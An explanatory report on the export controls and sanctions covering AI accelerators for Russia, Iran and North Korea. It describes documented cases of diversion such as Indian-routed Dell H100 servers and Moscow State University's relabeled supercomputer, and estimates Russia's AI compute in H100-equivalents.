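# How Russia, Iran and North Korea obtain AI computing power, and what denial would remain after a theft of frontier model weights

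## What are Russia, Iran and North Korea forbidden to buy, and who enforces it?

Russia, Iran and North Korea face some of the strictest trade restrictions in the world, including on the processors that run modern AI. The United States forbids the sale of these processors to all three. The European Union has its own bans, and since 2017 a UN Security Council resolution has required every member state to keep machinery and electronics out of North Korea. All three states still get some computing power for AI from intermediaries (companies that buy restricted goods and pass them on), old or consumer equipment, Chinese suppliers and rented servers abroad. The amounts matter because a state that stole one of the world's most capable AI models would skip the expensive work of making it but would still need machines to run it. Compute denial is the effort to keep a state from owning or renting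 those machines.

### Accelerators, weights and a unit of count

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is overwhelmingly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. It does many thousands of small multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few long chains of instructions. The American company Nvidia sells most accelerators. Its H100, which went on sale in 2022, is still the usual reference point. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that works well for AI models. Accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw video games. A gaming card from a shop can do the same arithmetic, but it has less memory and slower connections to other chips.

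A trained AI model is stored as one or more files. These contain the model weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Most companies with a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, keep the weights secret, which is why a thief would want them.

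The standard data-center machine for AI is a server with eight accelerators, and investigators usually count shipments in these servers. An accelerator needs a model's weights in its own memory to answer at a useful speed, but a large model's weights don't fit on one accelerator. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, about six times what one H100 can hold. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, and eight is roughly as many as a manufacturer can comfortably power, cool and wire directly to one another inside one box. Nvidia has since moved its top products to cabinets of 72 linked accelerators.

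Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce answers, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training, but serving millions of users takes many copies.

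Stockpiles mix several generations of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's on-paper 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, comes out at about 0.66, and Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 2.5. OpenAI had use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That equals some 217,000 servers with eight H100s each, and each such server draws about 10 kilowatts. The unit doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same rating as the H100 but about three-quarters more memory, so it can hold a much larger part of a model.

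### How American rules follow a chip abroad

Export controls forbid selling or passing on listed goods and technology without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most U.S. export controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions, which apply to people, companies and governments and to the money they move. The Justice Department prosecutes violations of export controls and sanctions.

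Factories in Taiwan make the H100, and most AI servers are assembled in Asia or Mexico, so these controls would matter little if they stopped at the American border. The EAR therefore also applies to foreign-made goods in two cases. The first is when controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the value of a product bound for Russia, or more than 10 percent for Iran and North Korea. The second falls under what is called a foreign direct product rule, which covers even a product with no American parts if certain American technology or software went into making it, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology. The Commerce Department created a rule of this kind for the whole of Russia in 2022. Practically every advanced chip meets the test, since chip designers rely on American design software and chip factories on American machines.

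If a trader in Mumbai buys an eight-accelerator server and sells it to a firm in Moscow, the trader may well have broken no Indian law, because India has imposed no sanctions on Russia. But American law treats the sale as a re-export of a controlled item, which needs a license that the Bureau of Industry and Security would almost certainly refuse. The same is true for sellers in Dubai, Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, though Malaysia has also required its own permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Sellers in the EU, Japan and other partner countries are exempt from the Russian direct product rule because their governments have committed to similar controls. Sellers in India, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and China do not have this exemption.

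Washington can penalize a trader in Mumbai even though American agents cannot arrest him there. It can add his firm to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that may not receive controlled goods without a license, or freeze the firm out of the dollar system. It can also threaten secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. Dendrinou and Nardelli (2024), in *India is now Russia's No. 2 supplier of restricted technology*, reported that the US deputy treasury secretary sent Indian business leaders a letter in July 2024 warning them, and through them their banks, of this risk. Western governments had by then sanctioned several Indian firms. Indian shipments of restricted goods to Russia still reached $95 million that month, according to unnamed officials, who also complained that Indian diplomats gave them little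 response. The figure combines microchips, circuits and machine tools, so it does not show how many AI accelerators were included, if any.

The Iranian cases look similar. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury and State departments penalized 13 people and entities, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components. Such penalties deter banks with dollar business to protect much more than they deter shell companies, which their owners can set up and abandon within months. That leaves room for a gray market, the trade in genuine goods outside the channels their maker authorizes.

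### Russia

Western governments restricted sales to Russia's military and oil industry after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but most Russian companies could still buy American and European computers until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), which took effect on 24 February, created two direct product rules, one for the whole country and a stricter one for its military buyers. The license requirement at first covered the categories of the American control list that include electronics and computers. Weeks later, the bureau extended it to the remaining categories and broadened the direct product rule to match, according to the National Law Review.

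The current US rule on exports to Russia and Belarus has no performance threshold. The official online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *§ 746.8 Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, requires a license for every item on the control list, including both an H100 and a modest gaming card. Goods that aren't on the list can still need a license because of their customs code. One list of such goods, a supplement mentioned in ArentFox Schiff's *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls*, includes processing units and processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) widened the controls further in June 2024.

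Officials review applications under a policy of denial, with no exceptions for the military buyers. For other buyers, they may consider individual cases, such as those involving flight safety, humanitarian needs or the Russian subsidiaries of American and allied companies. News organizations and diplomats also have small exemptions. A Russian-owned data center seems unlikely to qualify under any of these.

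The EU's counterpart is Regulation 833/2014, which dates from the Crimean crisis. Since February 2022 it has banned the sale to any Russian buyer of dual-use goods (civilian products with military applications) and a long list of advanced technology, including electronics and computers. It binds European citizens, European companies and anyone doing business on EU territory. It has no equivalent of the direct product rule, so it doesn't cover a Malaysian company reselling a Taiwanese-made chip. To try to compensate, the EU has since March 2024 required European exporters of the most sensitive goods to include a clause in most foreign sales contracts forbidding re-export to Russia. The EU keeps adding measures, and its ambassadors agreed on a 21st sanctions package in July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Ambassadors Agree 21st Sanctions Package against Russia* (2026).

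The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also share a Common High Priority List of about fifty customs codes, which customs officers and banks use to decide what to check first. Integrated circuits, including processors, are in the top tier. But the four governments drew up the list from the mostly cheap parts that Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of Russian weapons. The customs code for processors covers both two-dollar microcontrollers and data-center chips. So although trade statistics built on the list are good evidence that restricted electronics reach Russia, they are weak evidence about AI hardware.

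No UN sanctions stand behind any of this, since Russia can veto them.

### Iran

The American embargo on Iran is older and wider. eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), whose core prohibitions date from May 1995, bar anyone in the United States, and Americans anywhere, from supplying Iran with goods, technology or services. The ban includes sales to a buyer in a third country if the seller has reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. The Treasury's rule for foreign re-exporters is narrower. It covers only goods originally exported from the United States, and it stops applying once a foreign manufacturer has substantially transformed them or built them into a product in which they account for less than 10 percent of the value. An accelerator made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Dubai may never have been in the United States, so this rule may not cover it.

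Commerce closed much of that gap in 2023 because Russia was firing Iranian drones at Ukraine. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) created a direct product rule for Iran and required licenses for a set of otherwise uncontrolled items, whether or not an American takes part in the deal. The items are listed in the same supplement used for Russia, so they include the same processors. Congress then passed the No Technology for Terror Act, and a broader version of the rule took effect on 23 July 2024 (Baker Botts, *Commerce Expands Export Controls Applicable to Iran*). Under the current rule, Commerce reviews applications for humanitarian goods and civil aviation safety case by case and generally denies others (eCFR, *§ 746.7 Iran*). The rule also exempts some ordinary communications equipment that the Treasury permits, so not every computer in Iran is there illegally.

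The UN's current sanctions on Iran are recent and contested. The 2015 nuclear agreement lifted the Security Council's earlier sanctions but kept a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring them. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025. Six earlier resolutions came back into effect on 27 September, according to the UN note in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). The resolutions restrict arms, uranium enrichment, missile work and trade in items with nuclear or missile applications, according to *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025). They contain no general ban on computers. They would cover an AI server if a government judged that it would serve one of the restricted programs, but a seller can always claim that the server is for a university.

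European law goes further, with a restored EU ban on exporting dual-use goods to Iran that also covers technical assistance and brokering, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). Companies had until 1 January 2026 to complete contracts from before 30 September 2025.

China and Russia, the two permanent members of the Security Council with the most to sell Iran, do not accept that the restored sanctions are lawful. They maintain that the three European states had no standing to use the snapback mechanism, as bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, expected both countries to mostly ignore the sanctions. In practice, enforcement depends mainly on the American embargo, which has tightened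 during the war that began with a US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026. In November the Treasury added more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals to its sanctions lists. The Treasury Department's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* describes this as an attack on the channels Iran uses to move money.

### North Korea

International law bans the hardware outright only for North Korea. Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, adopted on 22 December 2017 after a long-range missile test, requires all member states to prevent the supply, sale or transfer to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". These codes, from the Harmonized System that customs services use worldwide, cover much more than factory equipment. Chapter 84 includes computers and chapter 85 includes integrated circuits,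 so the ban covers laptops, gaming cards and AI servers. NK News' *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery, electronics, vehicles* gave the same reading at the time and noted that the limits on imports had received little attention. The paragraph's only exception is for spare parts needed to keep North Korea's civilian airliners safe.

The prohibition covers indirect supply and goods of any origin, and it applies to a country's nationals and ships as well as its territory. States must also seize and dispose of banned items they find in inspections. China and Russia voted for all of these measures.

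The Council has no border inspectors, so it depends on each member's customs service to enforce the ban. The EU wrote the ban into its own law in 2018. For years a UN Panel of Experts investigated violations and named the companies involved, until Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024. North Korea has a short border with Russia and a very long one with China, and how strictly the ban is enforced there now depends on those two governments.

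The United States also has its own embargo on North Korea, which began with the Korean War in 1950. Washington relaxed it in 2000 and later rebuilt it. The Commerce Department requires a license to export nearly everything except food and medicine, and an executive order of March 2016 bars Americans from exporting any goods, services or technology to the country. By 2017, American sanctions on North Korea were more severe than those on Iran between 2009 and 2013, according to the law firm Steptoe's *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375*.

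| State | Ban on AI hardware | Imposed by | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Everything on the US control list, plus ordinary processors by customs code; dual-use and advanced technology from the EU | United States, EU and partner countries; no UN ban | February 2022 |
| Iran | Nearly all American goods and many foreign-made ones; dual-use goods from the EU; items with nuclear or missile uses from any UN member | United States, EU, UN | 1995 (US); restored September 2025 (UN and EU) |
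| North Korea | All machinery and electronics from any UN member; nearly all American goods | UN, United States, EU | December 2017 (UN); 1950, in present form from 2016 (US) |

These bans concern equipment that crosses a border, and looser rules apply to renting time on a machine that stays abroad.

### Why China is a different case

The United States restricts AI chip sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea differently from sales to China, which most discussions of AI chips and national security are about. American controls on China work by thresholds. The main one, since October 2023, applies to a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which is more than three times the limit. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese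 market that scored below the limit. It can't do the same for Russia, because the controls on Russia have no such threshold. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites the litigator Brian Burke as saying that American firms routinely sell older chips to China, while most sales to Russia are prohibited or need a license that officials often refuse.

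Washington has also agreed to license some sales above the threshold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said in March 2026 that the company was starting up production of the H200 for Chinese customers.

China has a large lawful trade in chips. It imported $349.4 billion worth of semiconductors in 2023, according to Gerut, whereas all the materials Russia obtained for its military production in the first ten months of that year were worth $8.8 billion. China also designs and manufactures its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make anything comparable, so every modern accelerator in those countries has come from abroad.

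Smugglers also supply China. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, who has pleaded not guilty, ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's machines there. Some of the transit countries are the same, including Turkey and the Emirates. David Rybicki, a white-collar defense lawyer, told Gerut that the top priority for enforcement is "anything with a China nexus". If he is right, enforcement against Russia is less urgent, even though the ban on Russia is stricter.

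China is also a possible supplier. Beijing has imposed no sanctions on Russia and rejects the ones restored against Iran. A Chinese company that resold Nvidia servers to either country would violate American rules that Beijing regards as illegitimate. Selling them to North Korea would violate a resolution that China voted for.

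## How do AI accelerators reach Russia?

Nvidia and Dell stopped selling to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russian importers have since bought some of their most advanced hardware from traders in countries that don't enforce the Western bans. Journalists have traced this trade through customs records and Russia's procurement website. The best-documented cases are a series of server shipments from India, a supercomputer at Moscow State University and several hundred small sales of Nvidia products from around the world. Only the Indian shipments involved thousands of accelerators.

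### The drugmaker in Mumbai

In the Bloomberg investigation *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai maker of generic medicines, shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. They used data from two trade-tracking firms and valued the shipments at about $300 million.

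The XE9680 was Dell's most advanced server at the time. Each one holds eight accelerators, so 1,111 servers would have contained 8,888. Specification data exist for 998 of the servers and list Nvidia H100s, for a total of 7,984. The other 113 servers held 904 accelerators of unknown type, which may also have been H100s or a rival chip that Dell fits in the same server, such as AMD's MI300X.

Most of the servers came from Malaysia, which shipping documents list as the country of origin for at least 834 of them, according to the investigation in The Edge Malaysia (2024). Dell International Services India, a Dell subsidiary, ordered the machines from Malaysia, and the documents name the Singapore branch of another subsidiary, Dell Global BV, as the supplier. Up to this point, Dell was moving its own products within its group, to a country where it could lawfully sell them. India imported 1,407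 servers of this model from Malaysia between March and August 2024. If all of Shreya's machines came from those imports, nearly four in five of the imported servers went on to Russia.

Nobody has documented how the servers got from Dell's Indian subsidiary to a drugmaker. Dell sells partly through distributors and resellers, so the servers may have passed through one or more of them.

Shreya's founder set it up in Moscow in 1995 to distribute medicines. Between 2011 and 2013 it borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, which the Russian state later made the main lender to its defense industry. Shreya still owed that bank most of its debt in 2022–23. Its medicine business with Russia was small compared with its server sales, at $22 million between January 2022 and August 2024. The debt may help explain why a drugmaker began selling servers to Russia, though Bloomberg reported no evidence that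 the bank arranged or financed the sales.

Shreya began in September 2022 by selling $755,333 worth of assorted computer hardware to Lanprint, a Russian trading company. The United States sanctioned Lanprint a year later, together with a second Russian firm, Silkway. Two months before the sanctions, Shreya had stopped dealing with both and started selling to a new company, Main Chain. The trade data can't show whether Shreya had some warning or simply changed buyers often. Main Chain was founded in January 2023, and its director had previously headed a travel agency and a tour operator, each with a declared capital of 10,000 rubles, or less than $200. Main Chain and another trading company, I.S, imported the Dell servers. Bloomberg did not name a final user.

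Main Chain also bought from Hayers Infotech, an Indian company registered at Shreya's address. Between them, Shreya and Hayers exported $434 million worth of high-tech goods to Russia after February 2022.

On 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published its findings, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya. The Treasury's explanation, quoted in *OFAC FAQ 1198* (2024), confirms that Shreya sent Russia hundreds of shipments of American-branded technology, including servers designed for AI, but values them at "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million. The Treasury may have counted only what it could document, or the commercial trade data may contain duplicate entries. The figure of 8,888 still depends on one set of commercial data and on the assumption that every server arrived with all eight slots filled.

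Shreya did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Dell said it ended sales, service and support in Russia in February 2022 and that it cuts off partners who break export rules. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to ensure "full compliance" and act on any violations they find. The Malaysian trade ministry and prime minister's office did not reply.

An unnamed senior Indian official told Bloomberg that India's exports of controlled goods complied fully with its own laws. After the United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies at once, the foreign ministry's spokesman said publicly that they had not violated Indian law and that the government was informing Indian firms about export controls, ThePrint reported. The ministry seems to be right about the narrow question of Indian law.

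### A supercomputer under an invented brand

In August 2023 the rector of Moscow State University announced a new supercomputer, MSU-270, and suggested that it might be the second or third most powerful in the world. Supercomputer specialists did not take that ranking seriously. Researchers who had used the university's older machines for years learned of the new one from the news. The university put its speed at 400 "AI petaflops", or 400 quadrillion operations a second, without specifying the number format. If it meant 8-bit operations, the machine matches about 200 H100s, or 25 of the servers that Shreya sold.

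The parts came from a company that sells on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress. *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by the independent Russian science publication T-invariant, found two contracts for the machine on the state procurement website, worth 1,935 million and 899 million rubles. Each tender had a single bidder, the Russian company Argo Technology East. The paperwork lists every component under the brand SOLAR PEAK, which doesn't exist on the world market. The journalists compared the components' specifications with those of real products. They identified the cables, modules and server nodes as Nvidia's, and the network switches matched Huawei's.

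Argo had also filed declarations that its products met the technical rules of the Eurasian Economic Union, the Russian-led customs bloc. The declarations list the supplier of SOLAR PEAK goods as GREATZC Technology, a Hong Kong company whose usual business is embedded computers for vehicles, aircraft and industrial sites. A former university employee who had seen photographs of the machine told T-invariant that its black boxes were ordinary servers from the American company Supermicro, with Nvidia cards and AMD processors inside. If so, the university recorded hardware from at least four well-known manufacturers under a name that belonged to none of them.

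The government had first set aside money for the machine in December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian university could then still order directly from Nvidia, and the company's engineers were available to help.

Published estimates of the cost differ because they use different exchange rates. T-invariant converted the two contracts, worth 2.83 billion rubles, to $25–28 million in 2024. The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter* (2026) gives at least $37.4 million, which implies a rate of about 76 rubles to the dollar. The Moscow Times (2026) used almost the same rate that spring to convert the tuition fees of the university's new AI faculty. Both outlets relied on T-invariant's reporting, so the case rests on a single investigation, although readers can partly check it against public contracts.

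T-invariant wrote to Nvidia's offices in Europe, China and the United States but had received no answer when it published. Its follow-up, *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* (2026), reports that the university uses the machine only for AI work and gives very few of its own scientists access. The university's AI institute, which Vladimir Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova heads, also does research with military applications.

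### Three hundred sellers

MOT, the investigative team of the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, produced the widest and most recent survey of this trade. It came out on 5 December 2026, according to the Polish report *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (Petryszyn, 2026). Yle's journalists examined customs records going back to February 2022. They found that more than 300 companies had sold at least $108 million worth of Nvidia products to Russian buyers, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). American or European sanctions already covered most of the goods when they shipped.

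That averages roughly $360,000 per seller, not much more than the price of one eight-accelerator server. Most sellers appear in the records only once. Chinese sellers were prominent, and others were in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Nearly 80 sellers, about a quarter, have appeared on American or European sanctions lists.

Yle looked most closely at two Finnish companies. Luminor, a logistics company near Helsinki, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St. Petersburg company under EU sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). Finnish prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions. He denies the charges, according to nra.lv's *“Nvidia” komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026), a Latvian summary of the investigation. The records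 list the other company, Finnlife, as the shipping agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak. Finnlife's owner says that EU customs authorities cleared all its cargo and that the goods weren't on any sanctions list.

The difference from Shreya's case is that a Finnish prosecutor can take a director to court for such sales, and an Indian one can't.

The Nvidia products that end up in Russian weapons are mostly Jetson modules, though press reports tend to mention them together with data-center chips. A Jetson is a small computer on a board, with a modest graphics processor, meant for robots, cameras and student projects. Orin-generation modules have 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory and draw at most 75 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, lists a Jetson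 Orin in an S-71M cruise missile, and investigators dated the part to March 2025. Other Jetsons have turned up in a V2U drone and in the wreckage of an MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone.

A module like this can recognize a target from a drone's camera but can't run a frontier model, because even the largest version has less memory than a single H100 and about a sixteenth of its memory bandwidth. The Jetsons are good evidence that sanctioned Nvidia parts reach Russian arms factories, but they are of almost no use for estimating how many large accelerators Russia has. They are also much harder to control than large accelerators, since they are cheap and sell in large numbers to ordinary customers. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it sells them to students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export rules. It did not respond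 when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

Larger accelerators also reportedly reach Russia through China. RBC-Ukraine cites an investigation by Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel about computer hardware, which described a network of shell companies sending H100s and H200s by this route. When stocks in China ran short, the Chinese intermediaries tried to buy from an independent American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. RBC-Ukraine gives no quantities.

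### Why Yle counted less than Bloomberg

Yle's total of $108 million covers more than four and a half years of trade by about 300 sellers. Bloomberg attributed almost three times as much to one seller over five months. At Shreya's average price of $260,000, the 998 recorded servers with H100s alone would be worth about $259 million, so Yle's total can't include most of them unless Bloomberg's figure is badly wrong.

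The most likely explanation is that importers declare the brand of the finished product, and an XE9680 is a Dell server whatever chips it contains. It enters under customs code 847150, which covers processing units in general, so a search of the records for Nvidia's name will miss it unless the importer described the components. Bloomberg's reporters started from the Dell model number and needed separate specification data to find the H100s. Even then, they couldn't identify the chips in 113 of the machines. *Sovereign cyberpunk*, The Insider's investigation of Russia's server trade, shows the same practice in its breakdown of customs data, which lists motherboards and disk drives under their manufacturers' brands. A search for either Nvidia or Dell would miss equipment labeled SOLAR PEAK.

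Other processors seem to drop out of the statistics in a similar way. Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot. But Rikor, a Russian computer maker, said it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023. One industry executive suggested that the wording of customs declarations accounted for part of the gap.

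The brand explanation is still an inference. Yle and Bloomberg may also have used trade databases with different coverage, and if the Treasury's "tens of millions of dollars" is closer to the truth than Bloomberg's $300 million, Shreya's sales could fit inside Yle's $108 million total. But the brand explanation fits how customs forms work, and if it is right, a count by Nvidia's name leaves out the machines that matter most for AI. Such a count also includes products that matter little for running large models, such as Jetsons and possibly gaming cards. Shreya's servers cost about $32,500 per accelerator. At that price, Yle's entire total would have bought about 3,300 data-center accelerators, and the real number in Yle's records must be lower. Adding Yle's total to Bloomberg's would be a mistake whichever explanation is right, because some shipments may appear in both.

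### How the chains work

A maker's control over its product weakens with each resale. Dell can check the company that buys from it and write export rules into the contract. It has much less control over that company's customer, and hardly any over the next buyer. An engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told T-invariant that Nvidia trains its staff to prevent sanctions evasion, but can do little to stop a Chinese company from reselling goods it has bought legally.

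India quickly became a transit country like Turkey and the Emirates. Officials quoted by Fortune (2024) estimated that almost a fifth of the sensitive technology reaching Russia's military industry came through India. David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, pointed to the huge volume of rupees that Russia had earned by selling oil to India and can't easily spend elsewhere. On that view, the servers were partly a way to turn oil money into goods that Russia wanted, so even an unusual seller like Shreya would have been useful.

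The intermediaries tend to be small and short-lived. The Insider found that server parts reach Russia through shell companies with no website or telephone number, and that the most common approach is to spread the trade over firms with small export volumes. The three main exporters of Intel, AMD and Altera processors to Russia in 2024 were shell companies in Hong Kong. The recorded recipients were mid-sized Russian resellers, but the final customers were often much larger companies.

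The Russian end of the trade looks more concentrated. The Insider found that six of about 150 Russian importers of storage devices handled more than half of the shipments. In its notes, it names Main Chain, Shreya's customer, among the large importers. Main Chain's rise fits the pattern of the whole trade, in which a company can be a year old, run by someone from the travel business, and still handle hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

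Extra companies also make it harder to see who the goods are for. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service describes Russian buyers adding intermediaries to conceal the end user, repackaging goods to hide their origin, and routing them through Central Asia, the Middle East, the Far East and Africa. The invented brand at Moscow State University is a similar form of concealment. Shreya apparently didn't need to hide its exports. It was breaking no Indian law, so its export records listed the Dell model numbers openly, which is the main reason journalists could reconstruct the trade. The best-known cases are therefore probably the least concealed, and the number of better-hidden shipments is unknown.

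### What a Russian buyer pays and does without

Each intermediary takes a margin, but little evidence shows how large it is. The best comparison comes from an American smuggling case that concerned China. Gerut reports that, according to prosecutors' allegations, one of the defendants ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, or about $227,000 each. Shreya's average was $260,000, or 15 percent more. The comparison is rough because about a fifth of the 750 servers apparently held chips that needed no license for China, and the two sets of machines may have had quite different memory and storage. Shreya's price was also recorded when the goods left India, before Main Chain and I.S added whatever they charged their own customers. For MSU-270, experts who spoke to T-invariant wouldn't guess how much of the budget had stayed with the companies along the import chain.

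A markup of 15 or even 50 percent would not stop a state from buying hardware it considers important. Losing the maker's help may be a bigger obstacle. Before 2022, Russian supercomputer builders worked with Intel or Nvidia from the planning stage. Sergey Abramov, a leading Russian specialist, told T-invariant that bringing in a chip by parallel import is only half the job. The newest chips are not fully proven, and when problems came up, his developers sometimes spent hours or days working closely with the makers' engineers.

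The engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules estimated that a gray-market buyer without support loses 20 to 30 percent of the performance but still gets a working machine. Applied to Shreya's 7,984 H100s, that would leave the equivalent of about 5,600 to 6,400. This is one anonymous engineer's estimate, though, and it concerns a supercomputer, in which hundreds of chips have to exchange data constantly. A single server running a finished model needs much less of this exchange and might lose less performance. The engineer also said that a Chinese company can avoid part of the loss by first building the system as its own test cluster, getting Nvidia's help with it, and only then passing on the hardware.

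Russian buyers also risk getting faulty parts. TechSpot cites 2022 reports that 40 percent of the chips Russia bought on the Chinese gray market were defective. Those reports covered chips in general, and complete servers that left Dell's supply chain a few months earlier are probably much more reliable. But a Russian owner whose accelerator fails can't return it under warranty and has to get a replacement through the same gray-market channels.

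Nvidia told Gerut in 2026 that unlawful diversion is "a recipe for failure", because its systems are growing larger and more complex and it gives diverted ones no service or support. This argument is more convincing for its newest products than for those known to have reached Russia. A cabinet of 72 linked accelerators needs liquid cooling and specialists to install it, whereas an XE9680 is an air-cooled box that fits in an ordinary server rack and that a competent technician can set up without the manufacturer's help.

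## How much AI computing power does Russia have, and can Chinese chips add to it?

Russia probably has about 15,000 H100-equivalents of AI hardware, though the evidence fits any figure from 2,000 to 28,000. No ministry publishes a count, and Russian companies keep data center information confidential, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). So an estimate has to start with the machines publicly known before the invasion of Ukraine and add the imports journalists have uncovered since.

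### Building the estimate

The last good public record of Russia's AI computing power is the November 2021 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, when Russian companies still advertised their machines. Yandex, the search company, had three, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development, had about 790 A100s in a machine called Christofari Neo, and the mobile operator MTS had 160. The A100 is one generation older than the H100 and is rated at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 0.32 times the H100's speed, so these 4,750 chips come to about 1,500 H100-equivalents. An older Sberbank machine with 1,200 V100s, a chip from 2017, adds fewer than 100, bringing the total for these prewar clusters to about 1,600.

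Some of those chips will have failed after five years, most of which passed without Nvidia's support. Ukrainian drones also targeted Russian data centers and supercomputers in 2026, but the damage is unknown. The low estimate assumes that a quarter of the prewar hardware is gone.

The largest known addition is the Dell servers that Shreya shipped in 2024, which contained about 8,000 H100s, or 8,900 accelerators if servers of unknown type are included. The US Treasury valued the shipments much lower. If its figure means $20 million, that would have bought 77 servers at Shreya's average price, with about 600 accelerators in total. Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer adds another 200 H100-equivalents, or 400 if its advertised speed refers to 16-bit operations.

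The Nvidia sales that Yle found could have included at most 3,300 data-center accelerators. The middle estimate assumes that a little under a third of the money bought large accelerators, which gives about 1,000, and the high estimate doubles that number. The low estimate excludes Yle's total because, if the Treasury is right, that total could already include Shreya's sales.

Servers that appear in no public record are the hardest to estimate. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, as reporting that "thousands" of gray-market servers arrived in 2024. Shreya's 1,111 would be only some of them. If the total was 3,000 and each held eight H100s, the servers beyond Shreya's would add about 15,100 H100s. A total of 3,000 is possible, as it would be about 9 percent of the servers Russia imported that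 year. The Insider, citing figures from the business outlet RBC, puts those imports at 35,000 servers of all kinds.

But many machines sold as GPU servers hold much weaker cards than the H100. Nvidia's A4000 was the most widely used GPU among Russian companies in a survey cited by bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. It is a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory and less than a tenth of the H100's rated speed. The middle estimate therefore adds only 500 unrecorded servers with eight H100s each, or 4,000 accelerators. This number is a guess, and a different guess could easily move the total by several thousand accelerators.

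| Source of hardware (H100-equivalents) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters from before the invasion | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Shreya's servers | 600 | 8,000 | 8,900 |
| MSU-270 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Other Nvidia products found by Yle | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Servers in no public record | 0 | 4,000 | 15,100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 14,800 | 28,000 |

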